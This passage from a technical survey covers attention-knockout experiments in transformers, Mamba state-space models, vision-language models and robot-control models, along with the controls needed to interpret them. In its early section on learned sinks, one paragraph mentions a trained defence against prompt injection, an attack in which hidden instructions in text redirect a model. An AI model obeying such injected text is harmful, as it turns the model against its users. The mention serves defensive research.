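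Learned sinks and gating don't always stop the first token from acting as a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss, but the first token was still the main sink in several heads. Partly for this reason, the final design left the learned sink out. Fu and colleagues report that the first token still gets substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4. The evidence for gpt-oss is mixed. Fu and colleagues' plots show no sink on the first token, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the BOS token rises and falls in alternating layers. It suggests the cause is that gpt-oss alternates between layers that see the whole text and layers that see only nearby tokens. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Anyone planning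 a knockout on a newer model should first measure how much attention the first token gets.

No published work appears to use attention knockout on a model with a learned sink or gated attention, so the predictions in the table are untested. Two studies of gpt-oss come close. *Heads of Security* trains a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The defence adds a learned penalty to the attention scores between different classes of tokens, and another to the score of the learned sink. A large enough penalty would amount to a knockout, but the penalties are meant to protect the model rather than to trace information.

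In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) changed the vectors at all positions after one layer and measured attention to the first token in later layers. They compared each change with random changes of the same size. In gpt-oss, their edit strengthened the later sink on all 30 new prompts, whereas similar edits weakened it in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. A knockout also changes the vectors that later layers receive, so it could alter the sink in those layers even if it doesn't involve the first token.

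## Knockout in state-space models

*State-space models* such as Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) pass information between positions without computing attention weights. Mamba reads a text from left to right and keeps a fixed-size running summary of everything so far, called the *state*. No position has direct access to earlier ones, so it isn't obvious what a knockout should block.

### How a state-space layer carries the past forward

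Mamba is a stack of identical blocks, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Inside a block, a short *convolution* first mixes each position's vector with those of the three positions before it. The result passes through a nonlinear function called SiLU and then updates the state. The block reads its output from the state, and a gate computed from the position's own vector scales that output.

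For one feature (one entry of the vector), the update is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ after the convolution, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state is kept. $B_t$ sets how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the output reads from the state. All three depend on the current token, so the model can keep a name in its state while ignoring filler words. This dependence comes partly from a *step size*, which controls how strongly a position writes to the state, according to *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026). A large step size also makes the state retain less of the past.

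### The implicit weight between two positions

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that this recurrence contains something like an attention matrix. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j$$

$C_t$ acts like a query, $B_j$ like a key and $x_j$ like a value. The product in the middle is the fraction of the source's contribution that remains after all the updates between the source and the target, and it has no counterpart in ordinary attention.

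Take the prompt "Louvre is in", a state with a single number, and $B$ and $C$ equal to 1 everywhere. Suppose "is" keeps 0.8 of the old state and "in" keeps 0.5. For the output at "in", the weights are:

| Source | Implicit weight | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| is | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| in | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

Setting the weight of 0.4 to zero blocks the edge from "Louvre" to "in" and lowers the output from 4.5 to 2.5. The edge from "Louvre" to "is" stays open.

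Mamba's recurrence has no way to block information flow between just one pair of positions. Erasing "Louvre" from the state removes it for every later position, and setting $A_t$ to zero erases all earlier tokens. A knockout therefore has to compute the weights between positions explicitly, which gives up Mamba's speed advantage.

The edge also captures less of a token's influence than it would in a transformer. In the example, "is" also determines how much of "Louvre" stays in the state. If "is" kept only 0.2 of the old state, the weight on "Louvre" would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Blocking the edge from "is" to "in" removes the contribution of 0.5 but not the effect of "is" on the weight of "Louvre".

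In the original Mamba, every feature has its own set of weights. Ali and colleagues estimate that this produces about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer has. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, a faster successor that groups features into heads with shared weights. The paper proves that Mamba-2's core layer is equivalent to attention without the softmax, with the attention scores multiplied by a table of decay factors. The idea of an attention edge therefore carries over more directly to Mamba-2.

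### Removing a weight doesn't rescale the others

The three weights in the example add up to 1.9. Implicit weights have no fixed sum and can be negative. Blocking an edge in Mamba therefore deletes one contribution and leaves the other weights in the row unchanged, without the renormalization that a softmax causes. *SEMA* (2025) describes Mamba as causal attention without the normalization term. Dao and Gu tried adding such a term to Mamba-2, but it didn't improve performance enough for them to keep it.

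Unlike some other recurrent models, RWKV divides by the sum of its weights, so masking a token would scale up the weights of the others, much as in a transformer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) gives the formula.

Mamba-2 also rescales in a different way, by normalizing the block's output after the gate. Suppose this step scales every vector to length 5 and its input is (3, 4). If the blocked source supplied the 3, knockout leaves (0, 4), which the step scales to (0, 5). The surviving content grows even though none of the implicit weights has changed.

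### How the convolution gets around a block

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried to cut single edges between token positions in Mamba-2.8b, a 64-layer model, by subtracting the source token's implicit contribution from the output at the target token. In copying and factual-recall tasks, the model could often still refer to the source token after this subtraction.

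They attribute this to the convolution, which copies some of each token's information into the next three positions before the token enters the state. In "Louvre is in", both "is" and "in" receive part of "Louvre" this way, so "in" has that information in its input even when the edge is knocked out.

Subtracting the leaked part as well is difficult because SiLU comes after the convolution. Suppose two tokens each contribute 1 to a convolved input of 2. SiLU turns 2 into 1.76 but turns 1 into 0.73, so applying it to each contribution separately gives values that don't add up to the output. Wolf and colleagues divide the output by treating SiLU as multiplication by a factor between 0 and 1, here 0.88. Holding that factor fixed gives each token a share of 0.88. They use this to build a wider attention matrix that includes the convolution and the gate. Removing an entry from this matrix would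 cut both routes, although the source would still influence the factors. They used the matrix to explain predictions, not to block edges.

The convolution can even be the main route out of a token's own position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt introduced three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then said that two of them gave a present to someone, and the model had to supply the third name. They patched the convolution's inputs separately for each distance and found that layer 39 moves each name one position forward before it enters the state. They could change the model's answer more than 95% of the time by editing the state's input at the position after a name. To block a name's information in that layer, a knockout would therefore need to cut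 the edge from the position after the name rather than from the name's own position.

### Blocking a token from every later position

Since they couldn't isolate an edge, Sharma and colleagues cut a token off from all later positions. They replaced, in windows of ten layers, the input to its convolution and state update with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks both routes, but it also changes how the token updates its own vector, so the intervention partly ablates the source.

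They measured the relative change in the answer's probability on 700 facts covering six relations:

- **Non-subject tokens:** blocking them in the early-middle layers lowered the probability by up to 50%.
- **The whole subject:** there were two separate drops, one in the earliest layers and one around layers 43 to 48.
- **The subject's last token alone:** the main drop came around layers 20 and 21.

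Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model assembles multi-token names in the earliest layers and needs the complete name by about layer 20 to recall facts about the subject. The drop at layers 43 to 48 resembles the late subject stage that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Activation patching on 400 facts supports this reading. The vector at the subject's last token strongly affected the answer up to layer 46. After that it had almost no effect, and the vector at the last position affected the answer instead.

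The experiment can't show that the last position gets information directly from the subject, because the knockout blocks access to the subject for every later position, including any that might relay the information. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't make strong claims about the last position's role.

### Blocking one implicit weight at a time

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues returned to blocking single edges, setting the implicit weights between chosen positions to zero. For Mamba-2, they rewrote the layer to compute the full matrix. They tested three sizes each of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, which uses the Mamba-1 design. They compared these models with three transformers: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

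The main experiment used nine-layer windows and 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models compared completed correctly. The patterns were similar when each model had its own set of correctly completed prompts. The drops were much larger in the smallest Mamba models, where nine layers are 37.5% of the total. Narrower windows brought those models' results closer to the others'.

| Source cut off from the last position | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
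|---|---|---|---|
| subject | drop in late-intermediate layers | drop in late-intermediate layers | drop in late-intermediate layers |
| relation | matters in later layers | matters in later layers | matters most in very early layers |
| last position itself | drop, then a sharp rise in the final layers | little dependence | little dependence |
| first token | little effect | little effect | strong effect |

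The rise in the third row is strange. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position of Mamba-1 from reading itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. By blocking one layer at a time, they traced this effect to the last layer. The models already answered these prompts correctly, so the block made them more confident rather than more accurate. Something in the last layer apparently lowers their confidence. Endy and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they attribute the contrast with Mamba-2 to unspecified design differences.

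### A first token with large weights and little effect

The missing first-token effect is expected, since Mamba has no softmax. Blocking an attention sink in GPT-2 shifts its weight onto other tokens, but in Mamba the weight disappears. Endy and colleagues also link the result to earlier evidence that sinks are more pronounced in models with normalized attention.

Even so, the first token may receive large implicit weights. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) measured these weights in Falcon-Mamba, one of the models in the knockout study. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 features in each layer and counted those in which the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. The count rose with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others. They call this the first observation of an attention sink in a state-space model.

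The two findings are compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues measured weights without blocking anything, and a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that much content is transferred. Their threshold of 0.3 also differs from the same threshold on softmax weights. Each row of softmax weights sums to 1, so 0.3 is 30% of the total, whereas the rows they measured have no fixed total.

### Features that remember and features that forget

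Each feature in Mamba has its own decay rate, so Endy and colleagues could block information flow from one position to another in some features but not others. They ranked the features by decay rate, calling the slowest third *context-dependent* and the fastest third *context-independent*, then blocked the flow from the subject to the last position in one group at a time.

Blocking the slow features had nearly the same effect as blocking all features, while blocking the fast ones had little or no effect. When the source was the relation, the first token or the last position itself, blocking either group had similar effects.

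The result for the subject follows partly from how the features are defined. A feature that keeps 95% of its state at each token still has 60% of the subject's contribution ten tokens later, while one that keeps 50% has about 0.1%. Fast features could hardly carry a name that far. The result still wasn't certain, because the step size varies from token to token and a small step slows forgetting in any feature. Endy and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational.

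### What the two studies support together

Both studies find that Mamba relies on information from the subject about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the network. Layers 43 to 48 of 64 fall in that range, and Endy and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt results show sensitivity at roughly 70% depth. Leakage through the convolution can't explain this sensitivity, since leakage would only help preserve the answer. Late use of the subject therefore doesn't depend on softmax attention.

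Sharma and colleagues speculate that predicting text from left to right produces the pattern in any architecture, because the end of the subject is the first point where recognizing it is both possible and useful. All the models in both studies were trained this way, so neither study can test the idea. The similarity between Mamba and transformers doesn't extend to every step of factual recall. Mamba has no MLP sublayers, and Sharma and colleagues found no component with strong effects only at the subject's last token, where MLPs matter in transformers.

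The studies disagree about the relation, although both tested the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1. Sharma and colleagues saw its largest effect in early-middle layers, as in GPT-2, while Endy and colleagues saw a significant effect only in later ones. The interventions differ in ways that could produce this:

| | Attention knockout in a transformer | Sharma and colleagues | Endy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
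| Positions that lose the source | chosen targets | all later positions | chosen targets |
| Route through the convolution | doesn't exist | closed | open |
| Weights on other sources | scaled up | can change | unchanged in the first blocked layer |

In "Beats Music is owned by", "is" and "owned" are within three positions of "by", so the convolution can carry information from them to the last position in early layers even when their implicit weights are zero. Endy and colleagues' method would then miss an early transfer that Sharma and colleagues' method detects. Relay tokens could have the same effect. Mamba may therefore use the relation as early as GPT-2 does. A knockout based on Wolf and colleagues' wider matrix could test this.

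The sizes of the drops are even harder to compare. If blocking the subject lowers probability more in GPT-2 than in Mamba, GPT-2 may depend on the subject more, the softmax may have increased the drop by moving weight to other tokens, or Mamba's convolution may have let part of the name through.

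## Image, instruction and action tokens in multimodal models

Vision-language models answer questions about images with an ordinary transformer, so attention knockout works on them without any change. A separate network, the image encoder, divides the image into equal patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small adapter converts these vectors into the format of word embeddings, and the model places them in one sequence with the text, usually with the image first:

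$$[\,v_1, \dots, v_N,\; t_1, \dots, t_M\,]$$

Image tokens occupy positions in the language model's sequence like any other tokens. When the image comes before the question, the causal mask lets the question tokens attend to the image tokens but not the reverse. Visual information can then reach the positions that produce the answer either directly from the image tokens or indirectly through the question tokens. Researchers test these routes by blocking all attention edges from one group of tokens to another.

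### Describing an image

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B with the query "describe the image". GPT-4 compared the objects in each new description with those in the model's original description. The resulting F1 score combines the share of the original objects that the new description keeps with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. In practice the highest achievable score is about 0.8, because GPT-4 doesn't identify objects consistently.

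| Image tokens blocked from | Layers blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| generated tokens | all | 0.4 |
| query tokens | all | 0 |
| generated tokens, query tokens or both | all except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image, the model still described the main subject but lost or changed details. For a photograph of pigeons around a bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel or a plastic spoon. It described a man's white cap as black. The query tokens evidently hold the gist of the image, even though the query is generic.

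The score of zero in the second row is harder to interpret. The model wrote that it couldn't see an image, and in some cases kept repeating "I'm sorry". It predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the query group. With the block in every layer, no query token has any information about the image, so the model has to choose that first word without it. Once it has written "I'm sorry", it may simply continue in the same way, although the later tokens can read the image. The result shows that the model needs the query tokens to read the image, but not that they must carry the content of the description.

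Kaduri and colleagues also measured how much image information the query tokens hold. They kept only the query tokens' internal vectors from a "describe the image" run and used them to answer new yes-or-no questions about the same image. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 84.8% with the full image. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised it to 81.5%.

They found the same pattern in the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, where layers 4 to 20 of 32 did most of the work.

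### One-word answers

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied short answers to questions such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They used four LLaVA models and about 5,500 image-question pairs of six types, and analysed only the pairs that each model answered correctly. They blocked edges in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

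| Target (reads) | Source (supplies) | Drop in probability | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| question | image | about 60% on average | layers 0–4 |
| question | image | about 21% for four question types, less for two | around layer 10 |
| last position | question | up to about 30% in one question type | middle layers |
| last position | image | negligible, except slightly for one question type | – |
| last position | itself | negligible | – |

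To find out what information reaches the question tokens at each stage, Zhang and colleagues divided the image patches into those that contain the objects in the question and all others. Blocking information flow from the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking it from the relevant ones caused most of the later drop. They conclude that the model first transfers general information about the image to the question tokens and then adds details about the relevant objects. Vocabulary projection at the last position fits this order. The answer appears in lower case in the middle layers, soon after the second transfer, and the capitalized version replaces it in higher layers.

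The paper's prose is a better guide to implementing the method than its mask formula. The formula blocks attention from image tokens to question tokens, which the causal mask already blocks, so code that followed it literally would change nothing.

### Where the two early studies differ

Both studies found that text tokens collect visual information and pass it on, but their results differ on the importance of the direct route, which bypasses them. Blocking this route removed about half of the achievable score in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment but caused almost no loss in the LLaVA experiment.

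The task probably explains part of this. A question about a door and a bed specifies which details to collect before answering, while "describe the image" doesn't. A description also has many tokens, and each may need a different detail. The experimental designs differ too. Kaduri and colleagues blocked the direct route in all layers, whereas a nine-layer window leaves 31 of LLaVA's 40 layers open, so the last position could still attend to the image in those layers.

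The results for the early layers also conflict. The largest drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B came from blocking attention in layers 0 to 4, yet InternVL2 produced nearly normal descriptions when no token could attend to the image before layer 20. Model size doesn't explain this difference in a simple way, because the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA has a weaker first stage than the 13-billion-parameter version. The early drop may also come partly from the size of the block.

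### Conflicts between image and text

*Instruction Anchor*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, examines prompts in which an image and a passage of text support different answers and an instruction tells the model which to follow. The main experiments ran 2,000 such prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking attention in windows of three layers.

The measure considers only words for the two competing answers, with up to ten synonyms each. It rescales their probabilities to sum to one and calculates how far the distribution $P$ moves to a new distribution $\tilde P$ under the knockout:

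$$\pm \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{\tilde P(y)}$$

The sign is negative if probability moves away from the answer that the instruction calls for. With one word per answer, if the probabilities of the two answers change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the result is −0.23. The measure filters out irrelevant changes in wording, but it could miss a block that makes both answers equally unlikely.

Stopping the instruction tokens from attending to the image or the passage caused a clear negative shift, while stopping the generated tokens from attending to either had only a marginal effect. When the model was supposed to follow the image, stopping the passage tokens from attending to the image also did much less damage than stopping the instruction tokens from attending to it.

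Instruction tokens are close to the answer, so their position might have explained the result. The researchers tested this by comparing the words that name the source to follow with nearby words about the answer's format, such as a request for a single word. Preventing the source-naming words from attending to the image or passage substantially weakened instruction following, while doing the same to the format words hardly mattered. Swapping the order of the two kinds of words made no difference, so the effect depends on what the tokens mean.

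The researchers also decoded the instruction tokens layer by layer, on prompts where the model had followed the instruction. The right answer scored higher than its competitor about half the time in early layers, which is chance level, and over 95% of the time in deep layers. Decoding can't show that the output depends on these tokens, but a further knockout experiment suggests that it does. In the deep layers, blocking the generated tokens from attending to the instruction sharply reduced instruction following, while blocking them from attending to the image or passage had a negligible effect.

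A captioning test extends the result to longer outputs. Qwen2.5-VL had to describe a photograph while the prompt contained misleading text. The quality measure, METEOR, compares a caption with captions written by people:

| Image tokens blocked in layers 14–16 from | METEOR |
|---|---|
| nothing | 20.0 |
| misleading text | 19.6 |
| generated tokens | 20.0 |
| instruction tokens | 2.3 |

This resembles InternVL2's collapse when its query tokens couldn't attend to the image, although here blocking attention in only three layers was enough. The unchanged score for generated tokens is compatible with Kaduri and colleagues' finding that details come directly from the image, because the generated tokens could still attend to the image in the other 25 layers.

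### Repairing errors caused by irrelevant images

Knockouts usually make correct answers worse, but Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used them in *Back to the Question* to repair wrong answers. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about one image, with or without five irrelevant images (distractors). The distractors lowered average accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, so most of the loss didn't come from failing to identify the right image.

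The knockout experiments covered 2,323 questions that the model got right without distractors but wrong with them, and 4,118 that it got right both ways. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the correct option in every rotation of the answer order. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0:

| Blocked edges | Errors repaired, layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All layers | Right answers lost, layers 9–17 |
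|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distractors to every other position | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% | 5% |
| distractors to all text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% | 5% |
| distractors to the last position only | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| everything before an image to that image | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 57% |

In the middle layers, stopping text tokens from attending to the distractors corrected roughly 1,090 wrong answers and made about 200 correct answers wrong. Stopping every other position, including the relevant image, from attending to the distractors corrected somewhat more answers, among them 92% of those the text-only block corrected. Stopping only the last position corrected almost none. Distractors therefore affect the answer mostly through text tokens that collect information about them, as relevant images do in the earlier studies.

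A general disturbance can't explain most of the repairs, though it might flip some borderline errors to the right answer. The same text block repaired only 7% of errors when applied to layers 18 to 27, even though that range has one more layer.

The 76% in the first row leaves about a quarter of the errors, even though the distractors are blocked from every other position in all layers and none of their content can reach the answer. One explanation is that the distractors still take up space in the sequence, which shifts the positions of the other tokens. In a separate control that supports this explanation, Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, and Qwen2.5-VL still lost 2.4 points of average accuracy.

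The repair only works if someone already knows which images are irrelevant. Huynh and colleagues therefore also trained the model to give similar answer probabilities with and without distractors. With five distractors, the share of questions it answered correctly in every rotation rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. The share was 64.1% after training on the same examples without this objective. After either kind of training, the question's tokens attended less to the distractors in the middle layers.

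### What group size does to the test

Image tokens are so numerous that together they can hold much of a row's attention even if each holds very little. Suppose a head gives a score of 0 to each of 600 image tokens and a score of 2 to each of 40 text tokens. Each image token gets about 0.1% of the weight and each text token about 0.8%, but the image tokens together get 67%. Blocking them triples the weight on every text token, so the output can change a lot even if the image contributed nothing useful.

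However, the number of tokens in a group does not reliably predict its share of attention. Qwen2.5-VL uses up to 1,280 tokens per image, so six images can take up 7,680 positions, but the last position gives them only 5.1% of its attention on average, and the question's tokens give them 10 to 15%. Blocking all attention to the images would raise the other weights by a factor of about 1.05 for the last position and 1.11 to 1.18 for the question's tokens. In InternVL2, the query tokens make up less than 5% of the sequence but receive over 60% of the generated tokens' attention. Part of that attention may go to a sink counted among the query tokens, because Kaduri and colleagues assigned every token to the image, query or generated group. All these figures are averages, so blocking may affect individual heads far more.

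Redistributed attention may also contribute to the early drop in LLaVA. Kaduri and colleagues found that generated tokens in InternVL2 attend heavily to the image in the first few layers and much less afterwards. If LLaVA's question tokens do the same, blocking their attention to the image redistributes more weight in early layers than in later ones. The patches outside the relevant objects account for most of the early drop, and they probably also outnumber the patches inside. Blocking an equally large random set of patches would help separate the effect of lost information from that of redistributed attention.

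The size of the target group also matters. If each image has 1,280 tokens and 100 text tokens follow the images, blocking five distractors from the last position removes 6,400 weights per head and layer. Blocking the same five from all 100 text tokens removes 640,000. Blocking each of the six images from reading the earlier ones removes about 24.6 million.

That last block made 57% of the right answers wrong. It also applies to the relevant image and stops image tokens from attending to the start of the prompt, which contains the attention sink. Much of the damage may come from these side effects. The comparison shows that this mask is a poor remedy for distraction, but it doesn't measure how much harmful information passes between images.

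### Robot actions

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi and colleagues compared the robot-control model π0.5 with another, OpenVLA, on four sets of simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, with 200 attempts per set. The table gives success rates with edges blocked in every layer. LIBERO-10 is the set with the longest tasks:

| Blocked edges | π0.5, average | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
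| none | 96.9% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| image to actions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| all text to actions | 83.1% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| only the instruction to actions | 95.6% | 86.0% | not tested |
| only the start and newline tokens to actions | 88.4% | 57.5% | not tested |
| between image and text, during prefill | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| between image and text during prefill, and all text to actions | 49.6% | 71.5% | 0.0% |

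π0.5 depends almost entirely on reading the image while it generates actions. OpenVLA needs both the image and the text. Blocking a few layers at a time on LIBERO-10 also produced different patterns. Without image access, π0.5 fell to 4% success at its most vulnerable layer, and the damage was concentrated in a narrow range. OpenVLA fell to zero in several parts of the network when its actions couldn't read the text.

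Token order and attention direction help explain the difference. OpenVLA places the image before the text and uses a causal mask, so its image tokens can't attend to the instruction. Blocking attention from the action tokens to the text therefore cuts them off from the instruction entirely. In π0.5, the image tokens can attend to the instruction during prefill, so the action tokens can still get information about it through them. OpenVLA's text group also includes a fixed prompt around the instruction, so its score of zero doesn't isolate the effect of losing the instruction.

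For π0.5, the researchers did block the instruction separately from the other text. On LIBERO-10, blocking the start and newline tokens lowered success by 36 points, while blocking the instruction lowered it by only 7.5. These two tokens carry no information about the task, but π0.5's start token is an attention sink. A researcher who blocked all the text and saw success fall to 39% might wrongly conclude that the actions depended on the instruction's content. The sink may not fully explain the drop, since Zheng and colleagues masked only the start token in their experiments and saw no loss.

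In the last two rows, separating image and text during prefill reduced π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-10 to zero, but also blocking the text from the actions brought it back to 71.5%. A second block can't supply missing information, so the model must have been able to do most of these tasks without the text. It must have failed under the first block because text tokens that lacked image information disrupted its actions.

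The same double block also shows that some tasks depend little on language. It blocks every direct route from the instruction to the actions, including the one through the image tokens, yet π0.5 still succeeded in about 70% of attempts on two of the four task sets. It had probably learned to recognize those tasks from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene, it succeeded in 10.5% of attempts, about the rate it would get by always doing the same task.

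### Shared stages and different architectures

In the models that place the image first and write an answer in words, visual information generally moves to text tokens in the lower or middle layers and from there to the answer. The studies place the first of these steps at different depths:

| Study | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0–4 and around 10, of 40 | 0–10% and 25% |
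| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4–20 of 32 | 13–63% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | 20–40 of 80 | 25–50% |
| Huynh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9–17 of 28 | 32–61% |
| *Instruction Anchor* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14–16 of 28 | 50–57% |

The ranges aren't equally precise. Huynh and colleagues compared three broad bands, so the transfer could be concentrated in a few layers of the nine-layer band they identified. Layers 14 to 16 fall inside that band, so the two Qwen results are consistent. Kaduri and colleagues' ranges also include layers where information flows directly from the image to the generated tokens.

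Even models that answer in words don't always route visual information through the text tokens. In Salazar and colleagues' patching experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B used this route to say how objects were placed but not to recognize them. The route also depends on token order. If the question comes before the image, the causal mask prevents the question tokens from receiving visual information, so only the image tokens and those after them can carry it to the answer.

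## Effect measures and controls

A worse prediction after a knockout shows that the prediction depended on information from the blocked edges only if the block worked, the change came from lost information rather than a general disturbance, and blocking other edges would not have had the same effect. Controls can test each of these conditions against rival explanations.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Control |
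|---|---|---|
| the block worked | the code blocked the wrong edges | check the weights, and run the modified code with nothing blocked |
| the model lost information it needed | the freed attention weight disturbed the model | leave the sink open, use a second blocking method, or block other edges with the same total weight |
| | the block damaged the model in general | test prompts that the block should not affect |
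| the effect is specific to these edges | any block of this size would have it | block equal numbers of random edges |
| | any block in these layers would have it | block other edges in the same layers |

Leakage isn't in the table because it makes an effect smaller, so it can't explain a drop.

### Lost information or a general disturbance

The more attention weight the blocked edges hold, the more a knockout changes the remaining weights. In an extreme case, *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies a learned vector at the start of the input from which Llama-3.1-8B can reconstruct a whole text. This vector acts as an attention sink and receives 20 to 60% of the attention in some middle layers. The researchers block attention to it to test whether that attention matters. Removing 60% of the weight multiplies the other weights by 2.5, although the researchers describe the block as leaving all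 other computation intact.

A better control than blocking a random position is blocking other positions that hold about as much weight in the same heads as the original target. A random position might hold only 1% of the weight, and blocking it would hardly rescale the remaining weights. If blocking the matched positions does much less damage than blocking the target, rescaling alone is unlikely to explain the target's effect. But if one position holds 60% of the weight, no set of other positions can match it, because together they hold only 40%.

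In that case, a second blocking method is more useful. Setting the source's value vector to zero removes its content without moving any attention weight, so if both methods ruin the answer, redistribution is unlikely to be the cause. If the methods disagree, as they did for the start token of π0.5, the result depends on the blocking method. Researchers can also leave the sink open, as in the negation study.

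Researchers can test whether a block causes broader damage by applying it to prompts it should not affect. Khan and colleagues did this in Laya, using questions with the original option names. Blocking the edges from names to markers hardly changed accuracy on these questions, so the block had not disabled the model.

For each block, *Progressive Cramming* measures how accurately the model reconstructs the text and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. A general disturbance would probably lower both. If the learned vector interferes with other tasks, blocking it should lower reconstruction accuracy and raise the HellaSwag score.

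### Comparing with other edges

The strictness of a random control depends on which edges it draws from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) identified four attention edges that together accounted for about two-thirds of an effect. The researchers compared them with 1,000 random sets of four, drawn from 32 candidate edges. If they had drawn from every edge in the network, most of the random edges would probably have been irrelevant to the task, and almost any plausible route would have looked special by comparison.

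The researchers then made the comparison stricter by using only random sets with the same makeup as the chosen set. Three of its four edges carried the current hidden state and one carried a move, all to the position where the model reads out the next state. The chosen set's effect was still at the 99th percentile. One random set had a larger effect, so they claim only that the route is unusually strong, not that it is the only one.

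Floro and Benedetto used a similar control in addition to their random heads. Besides blocking the edges between a cultural item and its related identity, they blocked the edges between the item and the unrelated identity in the same heads. The two blocks involve the same kind of edge and differ mainly in whether the identity is culturally associated with the item. If both had the same effect, the heads might link any identity to any item.

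Controls can also block other kinds of edges in the same layers, as Khan and colleagues did in Laya. This tests whether those layers are sensitive to any blocking, whereas blocking random edges tests whether the number of blocked edges explains the effect.

### Heads that attend and heads that matter

Wahba and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which attention heads to block. They had six vision-language models caption 1,449 images from the PASCAL dataset and 1,000 from COCO, then tested the words that named objects in the images. For each word, their method, WISH, ranked the heads by how much the word's score should fall if a head's attention to the image were blocked. It selected the heads ranked above the point where the expected drop levelled off, on average 57 to 71 heads out of at least 1,024.

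They then blocked all the selected heads together from reading any part of the image at the position that predicts the word. They measured the drop in the word's final log-probability in nats, the units of the natural logarithm:

| How the heads were chosen | PASCAL | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| WISH | 0.21–0.88 nats | 0.53–1.75 nats |
| strength of image gradients relative to text gradients | 69% of WISH's effect | 66% of WISH's effect |
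| attention to the image, attention to the object, or two other criteria | at most 37% | at most 37% |
| at random | at most 0.04 nats | at most 0.04 nats |

The ranges cover the six models, and the percentages are averages over them. A drop of 0.21 nats multiplies a probability by 0.81, and a drop of 1.75 nats by 0.17. Every set had the same number of heads. WISH had the largest effect in all six models on both datasets.

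The comparison with heads chosen by attention also controls for redistribution. Of all sets of that size, the heads that attend most to the image lose the most attention weight when the image is blocked. If the amount of freed weight explained the damage, blocking the image for these heads should do the most damage, but it had at most 37% of WISH's effect.

WISH outperforms the other criteria partly because it selects heads by estimating the effect of nearly the same intervention that the test applies, on the same word. The test is still informative because the estimate covers one head at a time at its own layer, while the test blocks dozens of heads and measures the final output.

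### More attention without better predictions

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* approaches the same question by increasing attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) instead of blocking attention. One hypothesis is that these tokens form a chain that carries context across a sentence. If so, and if attention weight reflects how much a token helps, attending to them more might improve predictions.

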